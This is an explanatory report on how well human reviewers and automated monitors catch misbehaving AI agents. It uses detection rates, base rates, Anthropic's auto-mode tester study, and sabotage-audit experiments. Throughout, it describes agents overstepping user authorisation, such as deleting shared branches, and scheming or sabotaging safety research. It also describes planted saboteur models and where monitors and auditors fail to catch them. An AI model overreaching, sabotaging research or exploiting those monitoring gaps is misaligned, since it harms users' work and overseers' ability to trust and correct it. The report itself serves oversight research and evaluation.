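# Training Human Reviewers or Building Automated Monitors to Catch Misbehaving AI Agents

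## What reviewers and monitors do, and how to score them

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to do things like run commands on a computer or send email. Agents sometimes take actions that their users or developers did not authorise and would object to. Organisations that run agents have two main ways of noticing this. They can employ people as reviewers to judge what an agent is doing or has done, and they can run monitors, which are programs that score an agent's actions for suspicion or block them. A monitor is usually a second language model, but sometimes a much smaller classifier. Both reviewers and monitors cost money and make errors, so an organisation that has to split its spending between them needs a common way to score them.

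Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case from the log. A user asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and it can exist both on a programmer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

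### Before the action and after it

The user could have stopped this deletion. In manual mode, Claude Code shows each risky command and waits for approval, so a person who read the prompt closely might have noticed that the command reached the server. Many people probably don't read that closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans.

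A monitor could also have stopped the deletion. In auto mode, a classifier checks the command before it runs, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic designed it to block a deletion like this one because the request was vague and the action irreversible. When the classifier blocks a command, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer route.

The remaining chance to catch misbehavior comes afterwards, when a reviewer or a monitor reads the transcript, which records the instructions, the actions, the tool results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system in which a GPT-5.4 model read the sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the several automated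 layers that the company had ahead of the human response by October.

Only a check before the action can save the branches, but it must decide quickly and on partial evidence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 short synthetic agent runs, measures how much the missing evidence matters. Its monitors saw only steps before the first openly unethical one and had to predict whether the run would end badly. They did better when they saw more of those steps. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, revises the weights in the marking scheme and discusses which applicants suit which staff. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare the way for favouring candidates picked in advance, which is much easier to recognise once the whole sequence is complete.

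Reviewers who work after the action have more time and can use the full record, but their work leads to repair and learning. Someone can restore the branches from a backup, tighten the agent's permissions or add the case to a test set. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) counts as oversight both following agents while they work and piecing together the causes after something has gone wrong. The timing affects how to read a score, because two overseers who catch the same share of bad runs prevent very different amounts of harm if one works before the action and the other a day later.

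### Mistakes, overreach and scheming

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by four causes. The first two are honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what its action will affect, and overeager behaviour, where it understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. The agent in the branches case had no hidden purpose, and its deletion could be either of these. The third cause is prompt injection, where somebody redirects the agent by planting instructions in a web page or file that it reads. The fourth is an agent pursuing a goal of its own, which researchers call scheming when the agent does it covertly. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see agents with goals of their own in practice, and it tuned its classifier to mistakes and overeager behaviour because it had real examples of those. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar list, and its *Technical primer* (2026)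 says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

These causes leave different evidence. An agent that has made a mistake has no reason to disguise it, so the command is visible in the transcript, often next to the agent's summary of what it has just deleted. Overreach is harder to identify because it looks like sensible problem-solving taken a step too far, and the overseer must work out what the user consented to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it.

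When an agent is scheming, its own account is not reliable evidence. Its summary and reasoning may both fit the assigned task, leaving only the pattern of its actions to judge. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its classifier reads, partly so that the agent's arguments cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. Other monitors do read the written reasoning, which can reveal intent before the agent acts, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties such monitors depend on are weakening. An overseer's score on honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do against a scheming agent.

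### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

Two numbers describe how well any overseer, human or automated, performs at a given level of caution. The detection rate is the share of misbehaviour it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate.

Anthropic reports that its deployed classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff. The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. A standard 95% interval for it runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Real misbehaviour is scarce, so organisations tend to know their detection rates less precisely than their false-alarm rates.

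Another weakness is that the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out any action that nobody noticed. The same problem came up in the comments on the LessWrong post *How we monitor internal coding agents*, which describes OpenAI's system. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, and a commenter replied that employee reports are a low bar. To measure a detection rate properly, someone has to know about the bad cases independently of the overseers, for instance by planting them.

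Two overseers with the same false-alarm rate can place very different burdens on their users if one judges whole transcripts and the other judges single actions. Anthropic's 0.4% rate is per action. If a session contains 100 checked actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the session is about 33%.

Most monitors produce a score, and the organisation picks a threshold at or above which the monitor flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more innocent cases. Anthropic's figures illustrate this tradeoff, although they compare two levels of caution rather than two thresholds on one score. A quick first check, instructed to err on the side of blocking, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The full process, which adds slower reasoning, wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary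 actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones. Reviewers also have thresholds, though less explicit ones. A person told to report anything odd will flag more than a person told to report clear violations, so the result of a comparison between people and monitors can depend entirely on that instruction.

### AUROC

Researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare overseers without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reviewer who answers only yes or no gives a single point on the curve. Ratings on a scale, such as the 0-to-5 scale used by the human annotators in *PreAct-Bench*, give enough points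 to draw the curve.

AUROC is a fair summary of how well an overseer ranks cases, but the overseer with the higher AUROC can be the worse one to buy, because AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no organisation would choose. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. Training one probe to do well at low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the intended operating point its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory result on test data that the researchers had already inspected, and a variant aimed at a stricter limit on false alarms did worse, so the result illustrates the problem with AUROC but is not grounds for recommending the training method.

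### Base rate and precision

Neither AUROC nor the two error rates depend on how common misbehaviour is. The workload does. The base rate is the share of all cases that are misbehaviour, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. The two are linked by a short formula:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are bad and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are innocent and flagged, giving the total share of cases that someone has to review.

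Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, 10 of which contain misbehaviour. An overseer with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% will catch 8 of those 10, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the other 99,990. Only 8 of the roughly 1,008 flagged transcripts will contain misbehaviour, a precision of about 0.8%.

Changing one number at a time shows where the trouble lies.

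| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real catches a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

Detecting every case of misbehavior barely raises precision, while each tenfold cut in false alarms raises it enough to change the work of whoever reads the flags. Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, hides this problem because an overseer that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of this company's transcripts. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general.

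If the original overseer reviews a test set in which half the transcripts are bad, it still flags 80 of every 100 bad ones and 1 of every 100 innocent ones, but its precision is now about 99%. Only the mix of cases has changed. A buyer who saw the test result would expect almost every flag to be real.

Published tests often use mixes of this kind. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and that no evaluation varied the share. They then tested their own detectors on synthetic agent runs. One had an AUROC of 0.879, a detection rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. About half of their test set was attacks, so those rates give a precision of about 80%. If attacks make up 2% of sessions, precision drops to 7.6%,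 or twelve false alerts for every true one. If they make up 0.1%, it drops to 0.4%. The imagined company's base rate is lower still, at about 0.01%.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless runs in the test. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that made difficult test cases. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% with the ordinary runs and 3.9% with the difficult ones. A precision figure therefore means little unless it comes with the attack rate and a description of the harmless runs.

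High precision doesn't guarantee a useful overseer either, because an overseer can achieve it by flagging almost nothing. *PreAct-Bench* recalculated its results for a base rate of 8%. This was the share of user requests that are malicious, used because no good figure for agents was available. On that assumption, every flag from GPT-5.4 was correct, but the model missed 31% of the unethical runs. Gemma3-27B, a smaller open model, missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags would have been false.

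### How many false alarms are tolerable

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, which is about screening outside AI, observes that most fire alarms are false and that people put up with them because the inconvenience is small compared with a fire. But searching phone records for terrorist plots would, by one rough estimate, give federal agents tens of millions of false alarms to chase for each real threat. The consequences of a false alarm also vary among monitors of AI agents. When Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually just has to retry once, so most of its blocks could be mistaken without much harm. When a flag sends a transcript to a person, every false alarm takes up some of that person's attention.

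For that second arrangement, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts staff can handle. Its detector had a precision of 97% to 99% in testing, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates.

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, suggests using such measurements to work out how much monitoring, and what kind, an organisation needs to use a powerful agent safely. At the imagined company, raising the overseer's detection rate from 80% to 90% would add one flagged bad transcript a day. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.1% would add none directly, but reviewers would have 108 transcripts to open instead of 1,008. Reviewers catch a flagged case only if they recognise the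 problem when they open it. If they overlooked half of the real cases, they would catch 4 of the 8 flagged, and better training might help them catch some of the rest. The company has to work out whether spending on people or on software would add more real catches at a tolerable number of false alarms.

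## People and monitors tested on the same cases

The imagined company needs to know how much misbehaviour a person would recognise and how much a monitor would. Detection rates depend heavily on how hard the cases are, so the company can't compare scores from separate tests. It needs tests in which people and monitors judge the same cases and the right answers are known beforehand. Researchers have published few such tests.

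More often, researchers treat people's labels as the correct answers and score only the monitor. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated safety test for agents, had pairs of annotators label 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe. Paired annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the runs. Individual annotators agreed with the test's model judge, GPT-5.4, about as often (78.1%). When an annotator and the model disagreed, the researchers had no independent way to tell which was wrong.

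*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) similarly scored a monitor against people's decisions. The monitor, for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, approved 99.1% of real actions that users had approved. Blocking a harmful action that a user had approved by mistake would have counted against it. The monitor also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overreached, but people were not tested on those cases.

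### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic published the largest direct comparison in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, where they approved or rejected the agent's commands when prompted. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run because only the text of the prompt had changed.

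The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The monitor blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were caught only by the monitor and 6 only by the testers. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
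| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance can't explain the gap. A standard 95% interval for the human detection rate runs from about 12% to 16%.

The column of commands the monitor allowed matters most for deciding whether to add a human check behind it. People caught 6 of those 116 commands (about 5%), but nearly 15% of the commands the monitor blocked. If people's errors had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the monitor missed seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

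Some of the human failure seems to be due to fatigue. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue also explains only a small part of the gap with the monitor, since even early in a session testers let through about five in six dangerous commands.

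### Could the testers have done better?

Anthropic's post gives no false-alarm rate for either the people or the monitor in the tester study, so the monitor could have caught more by blocking more. Other figures make this unlikely to be the main explanation. People reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of tool calls in the earlier test on the company's own staff. If both rates held in the tester study, the monitor would have been better at spotting danger while interrupting less. But the rates come from different settings, and users are right to reject some commands, so these figures are a poor substitute for counting how many harmless commands the people and the monitor each stopped in the study.

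The testers also had little reason to be careful, because a command that wiped the test environment would not have harmed them. The study measured how often people rejected dangerous commands, but they may have recognised more than they rejected, since a tester who noticed the danger might still have approved the command to get on with the work. Developers protecting their own code could well do better. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and Claude Code's real users, who do have something to lose, still approve nearly every prompt.

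What people expect to find probably makes a larger difference. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a post on the personal blog scalex.dev, reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs, players missed about a third of the threats on average. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, close to the miss rate of Anthropic's monitor on its own set of clearly dangerous ones. Players were warned that there would be threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats.

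This alertness came with false alarms. The players blocked a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time, and only about a fifth of them caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The game isn't a substitute for a controlled comparison, because anyone could play, nobody checked who the players were, and the commands differed from Anthropic's. Still, the wide gap between 13.6% and two thirds suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised a dangerous command if they had been looking for one. It is difficult to keep people alert in real work, where almost every prompt is harmless.

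People also approve fewer bad requests when they see more context. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that often look harmless but break a restriction the user set earlier. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient after filling it with data the user wanted kept private. Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke a restriction. Volunteers approved 55.0% of these bad requests with an ordinary approval prompt, and 24.2% with a screen that repeated the user's restriction, listed the relevant history and stated the combined effect of the action.

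In this report's terms, the better screen raised the detection rate from 45% to 76%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from about 8% to 14% and doubled the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence, rather than in chronological order, had an estimated benefit of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. The researchers describe their analysis, which they did not register in advance, as exploratory. They also built a monitor that detected 89.2% of 120 violations, but they tested it separately, without participants, so that rate can't be compared directly with the 76% for people using the better screen.

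### Could the monitor have done worse?

Anthropic sells the product that contains the monitor (described in a later section), and it published the result while announcing that the monitor would replace manual approval for most users. Its post does not list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was or how closely the commands resembled those Anthropic had used to develop the monitor. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which makes wishful scoring of those answers less likely but does not prevent a choice of cases that happens to suit the monitor.

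Detection rates depend heavily on which cases are tested. A command that is dangerous in itself is probably the easiest kind for a monitor to recognise, and Anthropic's earlier test, on 52 real overeager actions, had a lower detection rate, 83%. Results can be far worse when the danger depends on what the user intended. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated permission checkers in three widely used programming agents on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With the users' original wording, the checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of these actions. In one case, the checker allowed the agent to delete another user's files, but it blocked the same deletion after the researchers added a sentence limiting the request to the user's own files.

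A person might have an advantage in cases like this, because the user who typed a vague request knows what they meant and the monitor has to infer it. But nobody seems to have compared a monitor with the people who wrote the requests on the same out-of-scope actions. Until someone does, Anthropic's 89% is best read as a figure for visibly dangerous commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. At that level or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly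 requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level the company tested.

This evidence answers one complaint about the tester study, because real users had real code at stake. But users chose which mode to work in, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, in which case they would have suffered more harm under either system. Or people might turn on auto mode for their longest and most ambitious tasks. Without random assignment, or at least some adjustment for the type of work, the figures can't separate the effect of the monitor from the effect of who used it.

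The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions. The harmful shares would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. There is no evidence that the flagging was this uneven, but Anthropic's post doesn't give the counts that would rule it out.

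If the model used as the grader shares blind spots with the monitor, it might miss some of the same harmful actions, and auto mode would look safer than it was. Having people grade a random sample of the sessions, without telling them which mode each came from, could have tested for this.

Even taken at face value, the production figures compare two ways of running an agent, only one of which depends on people reading prompts. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, so a session with manual approval can include actions that nobody looked at. The comparison is fair for a company choosing its default settings, because it includes the shortcuts people take, but it is weaker evidence of what a reviewer would catch if reviewing were their job. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions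 themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Auditing a whole research project

A person who approves commands spends seconds on each one. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gave people an hour and a half for the much harder problem of detecting sabotage in research records. AI developers plan to hand over more of their safety research to agents, and a scheming agent could steer a project to a false conclusion. To test whether people would notice, the team had a human expert play the agent. The expert investigated 10 new research questions honestly, then returned to most of them to reach a misleading answer, producing 10 honest and 12 sabotaged records. The sabotaged records contained 33 deliberate flaws, 17 of them major enough to distort the main result.

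Twenty-five auditors with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety completed 104 audits, each on one record. They had the final report, the code, the results and a log of the work, and they could rerun experiments with unlimited computing. They also had two audits already written by Claude Opus 4.8 and could use any AI agent released by June 1, 2026. They knew from the instructions that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. After 90 minutes of active work, each auditor gave a probability of sabotage and five specific guesses about what was wrong.

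The auditors did little better than guessing. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which includes the 0.5 that guessing would give. In 155 chances to find a flaw, they fully identified it 27 times (17%) and partly identified it another 14 times. Their probabilities had a slightly higher average squared error than answering 50% every time would have. Their AUROC was 0.51 after half an hour, so extra time may have helped, but the size of the improvement is too uncertain to tell.

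A much smaller share of flags would be correct if sabotage were rare. Counting a sabotage probability of 50% or more as a flag, auditors flagged 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones, so about two thirds of their flags were correct. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 audits would yield about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones. A flagged project would be only slightly more likely to be sabotaged than one picked at random (1.6% versus 1%).

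Shenoy and colleagues also ran nine AI models on the same records without human involvement. This table shows the three they highlight. Each lead is the difference between the model and the human auditors, with a 95% interval.

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified | Lead in AUROC | Lead in flaws identified (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% | – | – |
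| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 0.15 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 8.4 (−1.8 to 16.7) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.33) | 14.4 (−6.0 to 33.9) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27.3% | 0.06 (−0.16 to 0.26) | 9.9 (−2.4 to 22.1) |

Every interval includes zero, so the study does not establish that any of these models is better than the auditors. The intervals are wide mainly because there were only ten research questions. When the team repeatedly resampled those questions and gave half credit for partly identified flaws, each of the three models scored higher than people in at least 94% of the resamples. For AUROC, the models scored higher in 73% to 95% of resamples. The best models are probably better than people at finding what is wrong with a project, but it is less clear that they are better at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. Weaker models had no such advantage. On the major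 flaws, with half credit for partial answers, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 11.8% and people scored 25.2%.

The conditions mostly favored the people. Unlike the auditors, the models could not run experiments and did not learn the right answer after each audit. But Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after the cut-off for the tools that people could use, so the table compares people helped by older models with newer models working alone. Part of the models' lead could come from that difference. The team had developed the models' instructions on the first four projects, which could also have biased the comparison, but this mattered less. When the team dropped those four projects, Fable 5.1's AUROC rose to 0.79 and the human figure fell to 0.51.

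One comparison avoids the difference in age. The Opus 4.8 audits that the auditors received scored 27.9% on major flaws and 20.3% on minor ones when graded on their own. The auditors, who had those audits, 90 minutes and a free choice of other tools, scored 25.2% and 18.4%. So there is no sign that, on average, the auditors improved on the list of flaws they started with. Many seem to have made little use of it. They mentioned the supplied audits in only 21 of 93 written accounts of useful tools, although nearly all of them worked with AI agents in other ways.

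*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had earlier also found that a model did better than people. On the same 32 transcripts, annotators with basic training had an AUROC of 0.65 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.86. The best model's better-known score of 0.87 came from a larger set.

The research audits were a deliberately hard test. One expert planned all the sabotage, had unlimited time to think and already knew the honest answer. A real agent working on a new question might not know the honest answer, and other saboteurs might choose flaws that are easier or harder to find. The figures show what one capable opponent could get past these auditors but do not predict a detection rate for research agents in general.

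### What the second audit finds

Two auditors can read the same record very differently, which average scores don't show. If someone could combine two human audits of a record and keep the better answer on each flaw, the average score over all 33 flaws would rise from 21.9% to 33.9%, again with half credit for partial answers. Combining all three to six human audits of each record would raise it to 47.0%. The models' scores also rose when the researchers combined audits made with two different sets of instructions, from 37.1% to 45.5% for Fable 5.1 and from 32.6% to 42.4% for Astra.

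Three half-hour audits by different auditors, combined, scored 39.0% on the major flaws, while a single 90-minute audit scored 25.2%. The auditors knew they had 90 minutes when they wrote their half-hour reports, so this was not a true test of short audits. It does suggest that adding another auditor helped more than giving the same auditor another hour.

These gains are an upper limit, because they assume that somebody can pick out the right answers. On the sabotaged records, about three quarters of the human auditors' suggestions matched none of the planted flaws, and the auditors' confidence was little help in sorting them, with a median of 30% for suggestions that matched and 20% for those that did not. A team that collected every suggestion would have more of the real flaws on its list, but also many more wrong leads to check. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on the design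 of the whole review system.

Astra, Fable 5.1 and Sol between them fully identified three flaws that no person had found even in part, and people fully identified one that none of the nine models had found even in part. A company that already runs a strong model mainly needs to know whether to add a person or run the model again. On the major flaws, a human audit combined with one from Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, and two Fable 5.1 audits scored 55.9%. With Astra, the figures were 44.6% and 47.1%. These differences are too small to show that a second run is better, but a person's 90-minute audit would have to be clearly better than a second run to justify the extra cost.

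Even combined, the human and AI audits did not fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws introduced as sabotage, and they missed five of the major flaws entirely.

### Auditing a whole model

The clearest evidence in favour of people comes from a different kind of audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the procedure Anthropic uses to check a new model before releasing it. They trained three versions of a model to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditing agent ran each of the five through hundreds of test scenarios. A researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

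The researcher classified all five models correctly. The automated agent on its own drew attention to only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into a summary and a set of average scores. All five models behaved somewhat erratically, so the averages for two of the saboteurs looked much like those for the harmless models. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

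In this test, a person was valuable after a monitor had sorted a very large pile of transcripts and before anyone drew a conclusion from it. The result comes from one auditor and five models, and someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 tries. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide. Treutlein and colleagues add that the automated agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones do. The experiment did not test whether better software for summarising the evidence could replace the person, so it can't show that this step needs a human.

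### The reviewers that nobody has tested

A company that wants to stop visibly dangerous commands that appear rarely among hundreds of harmless ones has good reason to rely on a monitor. The human detection rate in Anthropic's study was so low that the study's flaws would have to be enormous to reverse the result, and software can check the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first. Neither people nor current models reliably catch carefully planned sabotage of a long research project. The best models may do somewhat better than people, but not by enough to make their flags dependable when sabotage is rare. Monitors can do badly on actions that are wrong only because of what the user wanted, and people have not been scored on the same cases for comparison.

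These conclusions apply to the people who took part, few of whom resembled professional reviewers. Anthropic describes its testers as professionals, but they didn't know the study was measuring how they reviewed commands. The volunteers who compared approval screens completed two practice trials. The annotators in 2025 received only basic training because the researchers wanted to measure raw human performance. The one person who audited whole models had relevant experience but worked with an automated agent.

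Shenoy and colleagues' auditors came closest to learning the job, because they found out after each audit what they had missed. Their scores did not improve over successive audits. Among the 15 who described their background and had a usable score, those with more experience of machine learning or AI safety did not clearly do better. These results are weak evidence against training. No auditor completed more than ten audits, many did only a few, and the records differed in difficulty, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of practice. The auditors also earned nothing extra for catching sabotage. The researchers think that people with more experience of safety research might do significantly better.

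*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with programming agents, notes that there is little evidence on whether developers who know more about security risks are more careful in routine approvals of an agent's actions.

Companies that already employ reviewers could fill much of this gap. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that these companies plant synthetic attack transcripts among the real ones and report what share the monitoring system sends to people and what share of those the people escalate. The second figure would be working reviewers' detection rate on transcripts known to contain attacks.

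## Training people to review agent work

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of training people to catch misbehaving agents. Such a trial would train a random half of a group of reviewers, then test everyone on the same mix of transcripts, some with misbehavior and some without. Until one exists, companies have to rely on weaker evidence: the mistakes people make in user studies, a few cases in which people were told how they did and tried again, and trials of training in other fields.

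*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes many of the parts a programme would need, such as training in sceptical reading, planted errors and enforced breaks. It is a position paper based on earlier research into automation, and it includes no trial. A programme built from such parts could take a new reviewer through six steps.

| Step | Problem it addresses |
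|---|---|
| Written criteria | Reviewers don't know, or don't agree on, what counts as misbehaviour |
| Labelled examples | Reviewers don't know what misbehaviour looks like in a transcript |
| Practice with feedback | Reviewers never learn which of their judgements were wrong |
| Qualifying test | Managers can't tell accurate reviewers from confident ones |
| Planted cases on the job | Reviewers stop expecting to find anything |
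| Limits on shifts and caseload | Reviewers have too little time and attention for each case |

### What to put in front of a reviewer

The company has to decide what its reviewers will judge before it writes any criteria. Anthropic's approval figures suggest that this choice matters a great deal. Users approve 97% of prompts for a single action but reject 39% of plans, and a general reluctance to say no can't explain both numbers. A plan describes a whole piece of work, usually before it starts, while permission prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day in the middle of other work.

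The figures show that people engage with plans, which is necessary for catching misbehaviour but not enough. Users probably reject many plans because they prefer a different design, so the 39% is not a detection rate. Nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm or how many harmful plans users approved.

Training people to read commands carefully won't help if the approval prompt leaves out the information they need to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

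Plans have a different weakness, in that an agent may not follow them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One looked at the plan and the result and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." An agent that agreed to a harmless plan and then overreached could easily get past this developer.

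The developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. These shortcuts may have done little harm, since the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. We also can't tell from 17 interviews how common the shortcuts are. But an agent can pass each of these checks and still misbehave.

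A reviewer would probably do best with a completed piece of work, shown next to the user's request and a list of effects, such as which files changed and what data left the company. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing the reviewer all the changes together. The earlier experiment with approval screens supports the idea, because volunteers approved fewer than half as many bad requests when the screen showed the relevant history and the combined effect. Irreversible actions are an exception, because a person or a system has to check them before they happen.

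### Criteria that direct attention

People who aren't told clearly what to check tend to decide for themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked people to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading the tests themselves and comparing marks. Only some went on to look for where the AI was likely to go wrong, such as on unusual answers or on tests with zero or full marks. A reviewer of agents could make the same mistake by checking only whether the agent did the job well, not whether its actions were allowed.

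Standards also vary from person to person. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One task was to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. A participant noticed that the agent had returned five of the six and decided that this was "probably good enough". That is a reasonable choice for someone's own recipes, but a hired reviewer who did the same would be deciding what standard the company accepts.

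Useful criteria would therefore be specific. For the agent in the opening example that deleted shared branches, reviewers might be asked what the user had authorised and where, which actions nobody could undo, and whether the agent's summary matched the tool results. The criteria would also list what doesn't count as misbehaviour, such as clumsy work or an error the agent corrected before it did any damage.

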